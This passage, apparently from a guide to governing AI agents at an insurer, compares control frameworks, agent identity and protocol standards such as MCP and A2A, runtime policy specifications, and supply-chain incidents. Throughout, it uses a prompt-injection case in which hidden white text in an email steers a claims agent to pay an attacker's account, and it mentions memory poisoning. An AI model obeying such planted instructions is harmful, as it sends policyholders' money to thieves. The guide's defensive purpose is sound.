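A tester also couldn't tell which results would count as a failure of the policy, because it doesn't define a verified payee or give the limit. The payment rule, by contrast, has clearly failed if money reaches an account that is neither in the policy record nor approved by a clerk. The insurer could screen any proposed control by asking what failure would look like. If nobody can describe it, the control isn't ready.

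The payment rule still needs a policy on who may change the €1,470 limit, because the software would enforce one of €10,000 just as reliably.

### Frameworks for organising the controls

The insurer will need dozens of controls like this one for risks such as leaked data, poisoned tools and forgotten accounts. Published frameworks help it find what it has missed and describe its controls in terms that outsiders recognise. Four are especially relevant, and they serve different purposes.

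| Framework | What it contains | Use for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI | Deciding which risks to deal with, and who should do it |
| NIST SP 800-53 | A catalogue of security and privacy controls | Choosing and wording each control |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for managing AI across an organisation | Keeping the work going from year to year |
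| AI Controls Matrix | The Cloud Security Alliance's list of controls for AI | Dividing the work between the insurer and its suppliers |

NIST's risk framework groups the work under four functions. Under Govern, the insurer names the head of claims as owner and sets the loss it will tolerate. Under Map, it describes where the agent works and who can send it text. Measure covers the tests, and Manage covers choosing, funding and following up on a response. Using the framework leads the insurer to look for the risk that the payment rule addresses, but the framework doesn't supply the rule itself.

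Version 1.0 of the NIST framework dates from January 2023. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The diagram published with the draft shows the same four functions, so an insurer that organises its work under them now should not have to start again. Until NIST finishes version 2.0, contracts and audit reports should cite version 1.0 by number, because "the NIST framework" could soon mean either version.

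**SP 800-53** is much more specific. NIST wrote it mainly for federal systems, but any organisation can use it. It sorts controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. For the claims agent, AC-6 limits an account to the access it needs, AU-3 specifies what a log entry must contain, and AU-9 requires the logs to be protected. The SI family covers "System and Information Integrity" and is unrelated to the government's new use of "SI" for Super Intelligence.

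Many of the controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. The control on failed logins, for example, requires a limit on attempts but lets the organisation set the number. A companion document, SP 800-53A, describes three ways to assess a control: examine records, interview people and test the mechanism. For the payee rule, an assessor could read the settings, ask the head of claims who may change them, and try to send a payment to the wrong account.

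**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its use of AI and correct its mistakes. Its main clauses require the organisation to understand its situation, involve its leaders, plan for risks, provide resources, carry out its plans, check the results and improve. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must document which ones it uses and justify leaving out the rest. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

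Clause 8.3 requires the insurer to carry out its risk treatment plan, which includes building the payment rule. Clause 8.4 requires it to assess how the system affects people, such as customers whose payments the rule wrongly delays. Under clause 9.1, the insurer would monitor how many payments the service holds. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits, in which someone could repeat the tests, and clause 9.3 requires top management to review the results.

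The standard leaves the choice of controls to each organisation's risk assessment, so it doesn't mention checking a payee's bank account. Speeki's *ISO 42001 as the governance foundation for agentic AI* recommends that firms with agents explicitly address four matters: how much the agent may decide, what human oversight it needs at each level of autonomy, where to report odd behaviour and how to shut the agent down. A firm could hold all the meetings and audits the standard requires and still choose a weak control. The main value of a working management system here is that it gives the firm regular chances to notice the weakness.

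**The AI Controls Matrix** covers 18 domains, and the Cloud Security Alliance publishes separate guidance for different types of company. A model provider supplies the language model, while an application provider builds a system on top of it. The insurer is closest to an application provider, although it built the agent for its own use. This division helps when, for example, an auditor requests the claims agent's training data, which the insurer doesn't have because the vendor trained the model.

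The division is less useful for audits than it looks, because the advice to application providers mostly repeats the text for every other provider. On planning assessments by risk, it adds only that they should concentrate on secure integration, input and output checks, and user protection. The insurer would still have to work out that "output validation" includes comparing bank accounts.

### NIST's overlays for agents

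NIST is trying to use overlays to close part of this gap between general controls and particular AI systems. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to one kind of system, for instance by setting values that the controls leave open or adding explanations. An overlay for agents might specify how AC-6 (least privilege) applies to an account that software uses overnight.

NIST (2025) proposed the overlays in a concept paper on August 14, 2025. The project, now called COSIS, has five proposed use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and controls for AI developers. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline for predictive AI. This would cover a model that scores claims for fraud, but not an agent that pays them. NIST accepted comments until February 13 to help prepare a first public draft.

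As of early December 2026, almost 16 months after the concept paper, NIST still offered only that outline for predictive AI. Its project page described the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as planned use cases but did not link to a draft of either. A supplier that advertises an agent as "compliant with NIST's agent overlay" is therefore claiming to follow an unpublished document.

NIST has moved faster on describing the attacks. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until December 18. The taxonomy is meant to provide a common vocabulary and inform later standards. The insurer could use its terms to name test cases, but would still have to choose the controls.

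The insurer should choose controls from SP 800-53 now and record their codes, rather than wait for the overlays. The overlays will draw on the same catalogue, so comparing them with the insurer's controls later should be fairly easy. Their purpose will be limited to protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they probably won't cover whether the agent refuses claims fairly.

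### How OWASP's crosswalk works

With so many frameworks, the insurer could have to describe the same payment rule in four ways for four auditors. A crosswalk can reduce that work. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on September 1, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. OWASP suggests using it to see which controls address a risk, find gaps in coverage and turn its guidance into a working programme.

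In *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, Guilherme Junior describes an earlier, smaller version of the project with 41 entries: ten risks for language-model applications, ten for agents and 21 for data security. A user picks a risk, chooses a framework and reads the matching controls.

The row for agent goal hijack (ASI01) is an example of this. The middle column lists the matches Guilherme Junior highlights for the agentic risks, and the last column covers whether each would help with the email containing white text.

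| Framework | Match | Bearing on the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A.5.2, assessing the system's impact | Helps the insurer identify who could be harmed |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) | A.8.2, privileged access | Restricts what the agent's account can do |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern 1.7, as a basis for a policy on autonomy | Doubtful: Govern 1.7 is about retiring AI systems |
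| EU AI Act | Article 14, human oversight | Not binding, because the agent isn't high-risk |
| DORA | Incident reporting and supplier risk | Binding, but mostly relevant to suppliers and to the aftermath |
| PCI DSS (payment card security) | Requirements 6, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12 | Relevant only if the agent handles card data |

With this row of the crosswalk, the insurer could keep the payment rule, the test results and the log in one folder, and use it to answer parts of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, an ISO/IEC 27001 audit and a DORA inspection. Without the crosswalk, three teams might each test the same rule separately.

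But someone still has to read the original texts. A crosswalk can't determine which laws bind a particular firm, and two of the six matches depend on facts about the agent that OWASP couldn't know. The match to Govern 1.7 also looks weak. Retiring an agent and limiting its autonomy both require a way to switch it off, but Govern 1.3, on matching risk management effort to the organisation's risk tolerance, would be a better starting point for deciding how much an agent may do alone.

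The OWASP GenAI Data Security Initiative's *Security Policy* classes an incorrect match as a security issue, along with guidance that would lead organisations to wrongly believe they comply. The project aims to fix confirmed problems, or publish a warning, within 30 days. The insurer should therefore note which version it used and check the list of corrections before an audit.

### Why a match doesn't stop an attack

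Even a correct match shows only that two texts address similar topics. The best matches in the row are probably the ones on access. The insurer could satisfy them completely by giving its agent its own account, limiting that account to what the agent needs, and having someone review it every month. The email with the white text could still succeed, because the attacker needs only the agent's existing permission to pay claims. The comparison of bank accounts stops the theft, but none of the highlighted matches mentions it.

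A score can hide this problem. Guilherme Junior's web tool lets a firm select the frameworks it has implemented and see its gaps in 60 seconds. The result depends on which boxes the firm ticks, so the insurer with only a written policy could score as well as the one with a working payment rule. Firms can also upload security test results, which are better evidence.

An agent could pass one of the linked tests and still need the payment rule. The LAAF test suite sets a threshold of 5% for planting instructions in an agent, which appears to be the highest share of attacks that may succeed. If an agent just passed and each hidden instruction had an independent 5% chance of working, an attacker who sent 14 emails with one hidden instruction each would have a 51% chance of at least one success, and one who sent 45 would have a 90% chance.

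More careful crosswalks show how close each match is. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001* (2026) uses a NIST method that records whether two texts are equivalent, one includes the other, or they only overlap, and how strong the relationship is. It also records where nothing matches, as with the standard's opening section on scope, which is marked "no relationship" with a strength of zero. *ISO 42001 mapping*, which covers agents in financial firms, labels its coverage "full" or "partial". It rates its coverage of internal audit as full but its coverage of assessing a system's impact as partial. Such labels make poor matches easier to spot, but "full" describes the wording of a control, which can match completely even if the firm has never switched the control on.

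A crosswalk is more informative when it shows which controls are missing. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AIUC-1* (2026) compares OWASP's ten agentic risks with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements. These include agent identity and runtime containment (limits on what an agent can do while it runs). The payment rule is a runtime containment control, so an insurer that relied only on AIUC-1's text might not have built it.

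Other projects connect the risks to tests. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* lists 41 controls for the ten risks and adds concrete evaluations. The insurer can do the same in a spreadsheet, with one row for each risk and columns for the control, its owner, the last test and the result. The framework codes can go in the final column, so that an auditor can find them without confusing them with evidence.

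## Choosing identity, protocol and runtime standards

The insurer can enforce the payment rule alone because it runs both the payment service and the policy records. Other controls depend on outside companies. For example, if the insurer wants the claims agent to book repairs with a chain of garages, the chain's booking system has to recognise the agent, check how much of the insurer's money the agent may commit, and keep a log that an investigator could match with the insurer's own.

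If 10 insurers each agreed a private format with each of 20 garage chains, they would need 200 agreements. With a shared standard, each of the 30 companies adapts its systems once. Large organisations have the same difficulty internally. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa says US agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

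The available standards do different jobs, and a product that follows one may ignore the others.

| Job | Question it answers | Main candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is this, and who authorised it? | OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE |
| Connection | How do agents reach tools and each other? | MCP, A2A |
| Runtime policy | Should the agent take this action now? | Agent Control Standard, Microsoft's Agent Control Specification |

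### How an agent acts on someone's behalf

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose applying existing login standards to agents. The most important is OAuth, a standard for issuing limited-access tokens like the one that gave the handler's email assistant access to the mailbox.

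A repair booking might go like this:

1. The handler signs in. OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth, tells the insurer's software who the handler is.
2. The handler asks the claims agent to book a repair. The insurer's authorisation server issues a token that names the handler and the agent and allows a booking of up to €1,200 on one claim.
3. The claims agent passes the job to a sub-agent that compares garages.
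4. The sub-agent presents a token to the garage chain's booking tool, which checks it and books the repair.

OAuth handles the first two steps well but runs into problems when the claims agent brings in the sub-agent. If the sub-agent reuses the claims agent's token, it gets every permission in that token, and the garage's log shows the wrong agent. If it logs in with its own credentials, the log shows the right agent but not the handler.

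A better method is to exchange the token for a narrower one that names everyone involved. The OAuth extension Token Exchange can do this, but it treats the earlier names as information only. The booking tool has to base its decision on the user and the latest agent, so it can't refuse a request on the grounds that an earlier agent lacked permission. The token also can't show that the handler wanted this particular booking, since a hidden instruction in an email might have prompted the request.

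The last step crosses a company boundary. The garage chain didn't issue the token, so it must have agreed beforehand to trust the insurer's authorisation server and to read the €1,200 limit the same way the insurer does. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that NIST treats chains of several agents as an open question. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle delegated authority and how to tie an agent's identity to the person who approved its action. They also ask whether a user who is allowed to see several pieces of data separately should see the answer an agent produces by combining them.

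Several standards address parts of the problem. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, and the concept paper describe these:

| Standard | What it does | Use in the repair booking |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives running software an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically | Distinguishes the claims agent from the sub-agent |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Removes the agent's accounts when the insurer retires it |
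| DPoP | Ties a token to a secret key that its holder keeps | Makes a stolen token useless without the key |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Lets a token carry detailed permissions | States the claim number and the €1,200 limit |
| Transaction Tokens (in development) | Carry the original authorisation along a chain | Help ensure that the sub-agent gets no more authority than the claims agent |
| AuthZEN | Provides a common way to ask a separate policy service for a decision | Lets several systems consult the same rules |

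NIST recommends starting with what already works, especially short-lived tokens that give access to only one service. Many firms instead give an agent a permanent key, often stored in an unprotected settings file, and anyone who copies the key can use it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with principles for building such systems. Industry groups are also writing guidance, including the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). But the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that the identity systems agents rely on are "still maturing". The foundation's earlier white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, found that existing frameworks could handle simple agents but left delegated authority as a long-term question.

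Customers' own agents are harder still, because a policyholder could give a personal AI assistant the password to the insurer's website and tell it to file a claim, and the insurer would see an ordinary login. NIST says that the FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is exploring ways to give agents their own credentials tied to a user, but the work is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues' initial project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources.

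The way agents identify themselves has already led to a lawsuit. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a November 2025 case in which Amazon alleged that an agent from the AI company Perplexity broke rules on how software identifies itself to a website.

### Connecting agents with MCP and A2A

MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A (Agent2Agent) lets agents pass work to each other. The claims agent could use MCP to reach the garage chain's booking tool. It would need A2A only if the chain had its own agent that could, for example, negotiate a date.

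Anthropic created MCP and Google created A2A, but the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, now oversees both. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF, 2025) announced that the Linux Foundation formed it in December 2025 to take over MCP and two other projects. MCPowered, an unofficial site, reports that A2A had joined the Linux Foundation as a separate project in June 2025. The move put trademarks, intellectual property and contributors' licences under the foundation's control. The original maintainers still make most technical decisions.

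Neither protocol's popularity proves that it is secure. shuji-bonji's *Agent Identity* cites a Linux Foundation count of more than 150 organisations supporting A2A in April 2026. IntuitionLabs' *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) cautions that membership and activity show interest in open standards but don't establish that products work together reliably or safely.

Buyers also can't tell much about access checks from a supplier's claim to "support MCP". The previous version of the protocol made authorisation optional (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025), and WorkOS (2026) reports that the current version, dated July 28, 2026, does too. The table combines WorkOS's account with Sage IT's list of the current requirements.

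| MCP security feature | Status | Consequence for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who may connect | Optional | A server can follow MCP and still admit anyone who can reach it |
| MCP's login rules on a remote server | Recommended | The garage chain may have used another method, or none |
| MCP's login rules on a local server | Not recommended; the server takes credentials from the machine it runs on | The insurer has to protect that machine and its credentials |
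| Naming the intended server when requesting a token | Required under MCP's login rules | A token for the booking tool shouldn't open the policy database |
| Rejecting tokens meant for another server | Required under MCP's login rules | The insurer can test this by sending the wrong token |
| Managing connections through the company's own login system | Optional | Staff can grant and remove access in one place |

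It makes sense for authorisation to be optional, since a calculator running on one laptop has little need for a login. But the insurer should ask each supplier which version it follows and which optional features are on. It should also test the required features, because WorkOS says many implementations still omit the two rules that tie a token to one server.

A2A also mixes required and optional protections. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file describing what it can do and how callers must log in. The specification requires encrypted connections in live use but leaves cryptographic signatures on the cards optional. Without a signature, the insurer has less reason to believe that a card for "the garage chain's booking agent" came from the garage chain. Even a valid signature wouldn't show that the agent behind the card was honest or well built.

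The current MCP version makes it easier to compare logs because it documents a standard way to pass a trace identifier from one system to the next, according to mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*. If the insurer and the garage chain both record the identifier, an investigator can find the two log entries for the same booking without guessing from the times. Remote requests must also name the tool in a header, so a security gateway could spot a call to the payment tool without opening the whole message.

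### Two runtime standards called ACS

A perfect identity system wouldn't have stopped the email with the white text, because it needed only the claims agent's own login and permissions. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies similarly argued in a comment on NIST's August post that a system must also establish an agent's authority for each consequential action.

Microsoft gives the example of an agent with a token for the messaging service Slack. Using the token to post a meeting summary is harmless, but using it after the agent has read a confidential document is dangerous. Ordinary access control checks only whether the token permits posting. A runtime policy can also be based on what the agent has read and done so far.

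Two projects for enforcing policies on AI agents share the initials ACS. One, the Agent Control Standard, launched on May 27, 2026, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced on September 2 that it had received the standard as a donation. The other, the Agent Control Specification, is Microsoft's. A contract that requires "ACS compliance" should therefore give the full name and version.

| | Agent Control Standard | Agent Control Specification |
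|---|---|---|
| Backer | OWASP; two people from Zenity coordinated it at launch | Microsoft |
| What it defines | Points where agent software must allow a check, plus formats for activity records and a live AI bill of materials | A portable file setting out where, when and how to check an agent's actions |
| When checks occur | When the agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to action, stores a memory, runs code or calls a sub-agent | At start-up and shutdown, on input and output, and before and after each model or tool call |
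| Possible decisions | Allow, deny or modify | Allow, warn, deny or escalate, with the option to redact |
| Maturity | Public specification; work on identity and coding agents unfinished at launch | Version 0.3.1-beta |
| Licence | MIT, which lets anyone use and change it | MIT |

Suppose the claims agent tries to pay €900 into an unfamiliar account. Under Microsoft's specification, the software running the agent pauses before calling the payment tool and passes on a "snapshot" of the amount, the account and any relevant history. A policy compares the account with the one in the policy record and returns "escalate", and the software holds the payment for a clerk. If the policy check breaks down, the specification calls for the action to fail closed, so the payment doesn't go out.

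The Agent Control Standard would intervene at the same moment. Its launch announcement lists no equivalent of "escalate", so the insurer might have to deny the payment and have its own software refer the case to a clerk. But this standard covers more. Its bill of materials could help keep the register current, and it checks stored memories, which matters if an attacker plants a false instruction for the agent to use later. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes the aim as agents that people can inspect, trace and control while they run.

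Both designs depend on the software that runs the agent. In Microsoft's version, that software supplies the snapshot and carries out the decision. If the snapshot omits that the agent has just read a confidential file, the policy can't take the file into account. An attacker who controls the software can also make it ignore a refusal. The insurer should therefore keep its payment rule in the payment service. Runtime policies would be more useful for the email assistant, which has no comparable service to refuse a bad message.

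Microsoft's main argument for its specification is portability. Engineers build agents with various toolkits that each add checks in their own way, so a security team has to rewrite the same rule for each one. Microsoft's tests show that versions of its software for different programming languages return the same decisions, but they can't show whether another company's product would do so or whether the rule stops an attack.

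Vendors are introducing more candidates. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines runtime controls with optional hardware monitoring. *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance* (Gayton, 2026) reports that Okta, which sells login software, has brought technology vendors together around a shared architecture and controls.

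### Vendors that write their own standards

Companies that sell agent software or security products are behind most of these efforts. Both coordinators named in the Agent Control Standard's launch announcement work at the security vendor Zenity, although the announcement promises that no company owns or controls the specification. Microsoft plans to make its specification the policy language of its Agent Governance Toolkit. When OWASP announced the donated standard, it also welcomed four new commercial sponsors, and the head of one, WitnessAI, praised the standard in the announcement.

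The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts MCP, has similar ties. Its top-level members at launch were the companies that contributed its first projects, plus Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Bloomberg, Cloudflare and Google (InfoQ, 2025). Gold membership, the next level, costs $200,000 and silver costs $10,000, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*. Approved non-profit, academic and government bodies can join free as associates. The chair of the governing board, Nalley, is also a director at Amazon Web Services (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF’s First Quarter Success Story*).

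None of this shows that the standards are bad. Vendors understand the software, and a standard they refused to implement would protect nobody. Open licences also let outsiders read the text and continue the work if a sponsor loses interest. Customers have some influence too, since JPMorgan Chase and American Express were among the 97 companies that joined the AAIF in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

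The more likely danger is that a standard will require only what its backers' products already do. It might require a control point before every tool call, which is easy to demonstrate, without specifying how often the product must stop a realistic attack. A buyer could then mistake compliance for proof that the product works.

The insurer can check for this by running its own payment tests on two products from rival companies. If both claim to follow the same standard but only one stops the payment to the unfamiliar account, the standard omits something important. The insurer should also find out whether customers can propose changes to the standard, and whether anyone outside the sponsoring company can approve them.

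### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

A public body such as NIST could balance the vendors' influence. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. National Law Review describes three strands: helping industry develop standards and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies; supporting open-source protocols; and researching agents' security and identity. NIST coordinates this work, but companies still lead much of it, and any resulting guidelines will be voluntary.

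So far the initiative and related NIST projects have mostly gathered views. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists a request for information on securing agents, with comments due by March 9; listening sessions in April for finance, health care and education; and the identity concept paper, open for comment until April 2. The two blog posts on identity followed in August and October. The cybersecurity centre hopes eventually to publish a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. By early December, neither the guide nor NIST's control overlays for agents had been published.

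National Law Review expects the voluntary guidelines to become hard to avoid, because regulators, customers and courts will treat them as a measure of reasonable care. It cites Colorado's AI Act, which referred to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but Colorado has since replaced that act, which weakens the example. The prediction is still plausible for a financial firm, and Pillsbury notes that NIST's work often influences what financial supervisors expect. But the guidelines don't exist yet, so the insurer can't comply with them.

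### When to adopt an unfinished standard

MCP's latest revision illustrates the risk of adopting a standard early. Its maintainers published a release candidate on May 21, 2026, and scheduled the final version for July 28, which gave developers about ten weeks to prepare. WorkOS (2026) reports that the candidate deprecated three core features and changed how authorisation works. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) confirms that the new version removed the protocol's sessions and opening handshake, so servers that relied on them needed new code. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, called it the protocol's biggest update since launch. The insurer would probably have had a contracted vendor do this work, while the volunteer may not have had time for it.

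Waiting to adopt a standard also has drawbacks. If the insurer had avoided MCP, it would have needed a private connection for each tool, and replacing a tool could have meant building a new connection. National Law Review reports that buyers increasingly ask for MCP in tenders because they don't want to depend on one vendor.

An organisation can reasonably adopt an unfinished standard if the standard solves an existing problem and the organisation has the resources to replace it. An estimate makes the second condition easier to judge. Suppose the insurer needs eight days to write and test its runtime rules for one agent toolkit. A portable specification would take 12 days to set up and eight days for the rules, and a major revision would take ten more.

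| Toolkits in use | Separate rules for each | Portable specification, no major revision | Portable specification, one major revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 24 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 4 | 32 days | 20 days | 30 days |

With one toolkit, the insurer should wait. With four, adopting early saves time even if the specification changes once. With three, the decision depends on how likely a major revision is, which seems quite likely for a beta version. The estimate leaves out security, so a serious risk that only the new specification could control might justify the extra days.

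The insurer can also make a wrong choice easier to reverse. It could write its rules in Rego, an established policy language that Microsoft's specification supports, and keep the rules and their tests in its own files. It should also ask suppliers to export logs in a documented format. If a product stores the rules only in the vendor's control panel, its advertised support for an open standard won't make it much easier to replace.

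For the repair booking, the rule favours adopting short-lived OAuth tokens now, because the technology is well established and the need is immediate. The insurer should move its MCP servers to the July version after testing them, but it has no use for A2A until the garage chain offers an agent. It can postpone choosing between the two ACS projects while it has only one toolkit. It can also avoid the unsolved delegation problem by dropping the sub-agent and having the claims agent compare the garages itself. The garage chain would then receive a token that names one handler and one agent, which OAuth can already provide.

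## Buying agents and checking suppliers

Even if the garage chain's booking tool follows every standard, the insurer still has to decide how far to trust the chain, the model vendor and the volunteer. It needs to know which part of the agent each supplier looks after, what could go wrong with that part, and what it can do if a supplier doesn't do its job.

### Who is responsible for which part

Four parties usually share an agent. A model maker trains the language model, a platform runs the agent's software, tool suppliers provide the connections, and the customer decides what the agent is for. The customer's share grows as it builds more of the agent itself, as three of the insurer's agents show:

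| Part | Writing assistant in the office software | Invoice sorter that a manager built on a platform | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Vendor | Platform or manager | Insurer |
| Software that runs the agent | Vendor | Platform | Insurer |
| Instructions and permissions | Vendor, within the insurer's settings | Manager | Insurer's engineers, within limits that the head of claims sets |
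| Tools | Vendor | Platform's connectors, which the manager switches on | Insurer, through three MCP servers |
| Logs | Vendor, which may share them | Platform, which may let the insurer export them | Insurer |

The middle column is the easiest to get wrong. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a business platform as a "joint product" of the platform and its customer. The platform can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. The index found that platforms for building agents generally offer safeguards as optional modules, and that the customer usually has to tell people they are dealing with AI.

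Default safeguards can also mislead buyers, because they may not apply every time an agent runs. On HubSpot's platform, agents ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without asking. If the insurer's manager tested the invoice sorter by hand and later set it to run whenever an invoice arrived, the approval step might disappear. The insurer should therefore record who has switched on each safeguard and test the agent the way it will run in practice.

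### A tool that turned malicious

A package called postmark-mcp let agents send emails through Postmark, an email service. In September 2025, developers could download it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. According to Koi, a security company, the first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the package's developer, including any password resets and invoices.

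ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to September 17. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that Koi published its findings on September 25, so the version was available for about eight days before the public warning.

Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. ThaiCERT reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package was removed, which suggests that it did not usually get 1,500 a week. Koi also sells a product that blocks such packages, so its estimate is best read as a rough upper limit.

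A buyer could have caught this package by asking Postmark, which had never published its server on npm. Postmark tells customers to avoid any package that uses its name but doesn't appear in its official documentation. Outgoing mail logs would also have shown the unfamiliar address. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but as Koi points out, that did not affect the copies already installed.

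### An honest tool with a serious flaw

The program mcp-remote connects applications that can use only local MCP servers to remote ones. On July 9, 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) disclosed that a malicious server could use this connection to run programs on the user's computer. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, was an ordinary bug, but its severity score is 9.6 out of 10. It affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer promptly fixed it in version 0.1.16.

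RedGem's *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads* (2025) reports that the flaw affected more than 437,000 downloads, though one developer may download a program many times. Guides from Cloudflare, Auth0 and Hugging Face had recommended mcp-remote, so a buyer who followed well-known companies' advice would have chosen it.

A buyer probably couldn't have found the bug without a skilled code review. But it could have checked that someone was responsible for reading security warnings and installing fixes, and connected only to servers it trusted, over encrypted links. It could also have asked whether it still needed the program because, according to JFrog, applications such as Cursor had recently added support for connecting to remote servers directly.

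### A popular package with a stolen key

LiteLLM lets software call many companies' language models through a single interface, and Help Net Security lists CrewAI and Microsoft GraphRAG among the agent frameworks that use it. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The code searched each computer for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the suspected break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used when preparing its releases.

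Accounts of the scale differ widely. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, which many later reports rounded to 47,000. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry and removed the files, so its figures are better. Many of those downloads would have come from automated systems that install the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims was probably much smaller.

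Confirming the publisher would not have helped because, as Datadog Security Labs stresses, this was the real project, not an imitation. The risk depended on whether a customer's systems automatically installed the newest version, as PyPI estimates 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because it used fixed versions of its components.

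Many firms had never chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages that depended on it directly, 88% of which had version requirements that would have allowed a malicious version. An insurer could therefore have installed a malicious version by updating a different package.

### Fixed versions, and when to change them

Put side by side, the cases show that no single check would have been enough:

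| Check | postmark-mcp | mcp-remote | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the publisher | Exposes the imitation | No help | No help |
| Compare the package with its public source code | Reveals the added line | No help | Reveals releases with no matching source |
| Stay on a tested version | Protects | Keeps the flaw | Protects |
| Wait three days before updating | Too short | Delays the fix | Protects |
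| Follow security warnings | Helps after about eight days | Prompts the fix | Helps with the clean-up |

Staying on a tested version is called pinning. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records each component's version and a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of the component's file. If someone swaps that file, the checksum no longer matches and the installation stops, whereas a plain list of version numbers wouldn't catch the swap.

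PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a delay before installing anything newly published, and gives three days as an example. The delay works because researchers scan new releases in the meantime. A ten-day delay would have blocked both malicious packages.

Security fixes should be installed sooner than other updates. Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, skip the delay for them by default. An attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, so before skipping the delay, the insurer should look for a public record of the flaw, such as MITRE's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) for mcp-remote. It could then test the fix on past claims and install it the same day.

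### What suppliers disclose

Before buying, the insurer should put the same questions to every candidate:

- Which model and version does the agent use, and who can change it?
- Which tools and packages does it load, and who maintains them?
- Has an outsider tested the whole agent, or only the model?
- Can the customer stop one agent without stopping the rest?
- How long did the supplier take to fix its last serious flaw?
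- What can the customer take away when it leaves?

Buyers can answer few of these questions from public documents. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents, using what developers had published by December 31, 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, or 240 items, and found nothing for 135. Only four agents had a system card (a published safety report) about the agent itself rather than its underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no information on testing by outsiders for 23 of the 30 agents.

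Business platforms, the products a company is most likely to buy, did worst, lacking 66% of the safety items compared with 44% for chat assistants. Their suppliers mostly described safety in terms of data protection and compliance with general standards. A certificate of compliance with such standards is useful evidence of how a supplier manages its work, but it is little help in judging whether an email can hijack the supplier's agent.

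A supplier may have done testing even where its entry is blank. Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the agents, and some suppliers share reports only with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers invited all the developers to correct their entries, but only four sent substantive comments. Some entries will also have changed since 2025. Buyers can best use the gaps as a list of things to ask suppliers for.

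The answers can affect the design. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four autonomous agents had none. On some business platforms, the customer couldn't stop one agent without stopping them all. The insurer couldn't accept that, because stopping a faulty invoice sorter would also stop claims payments to its customers.

### Comparing models with public tests

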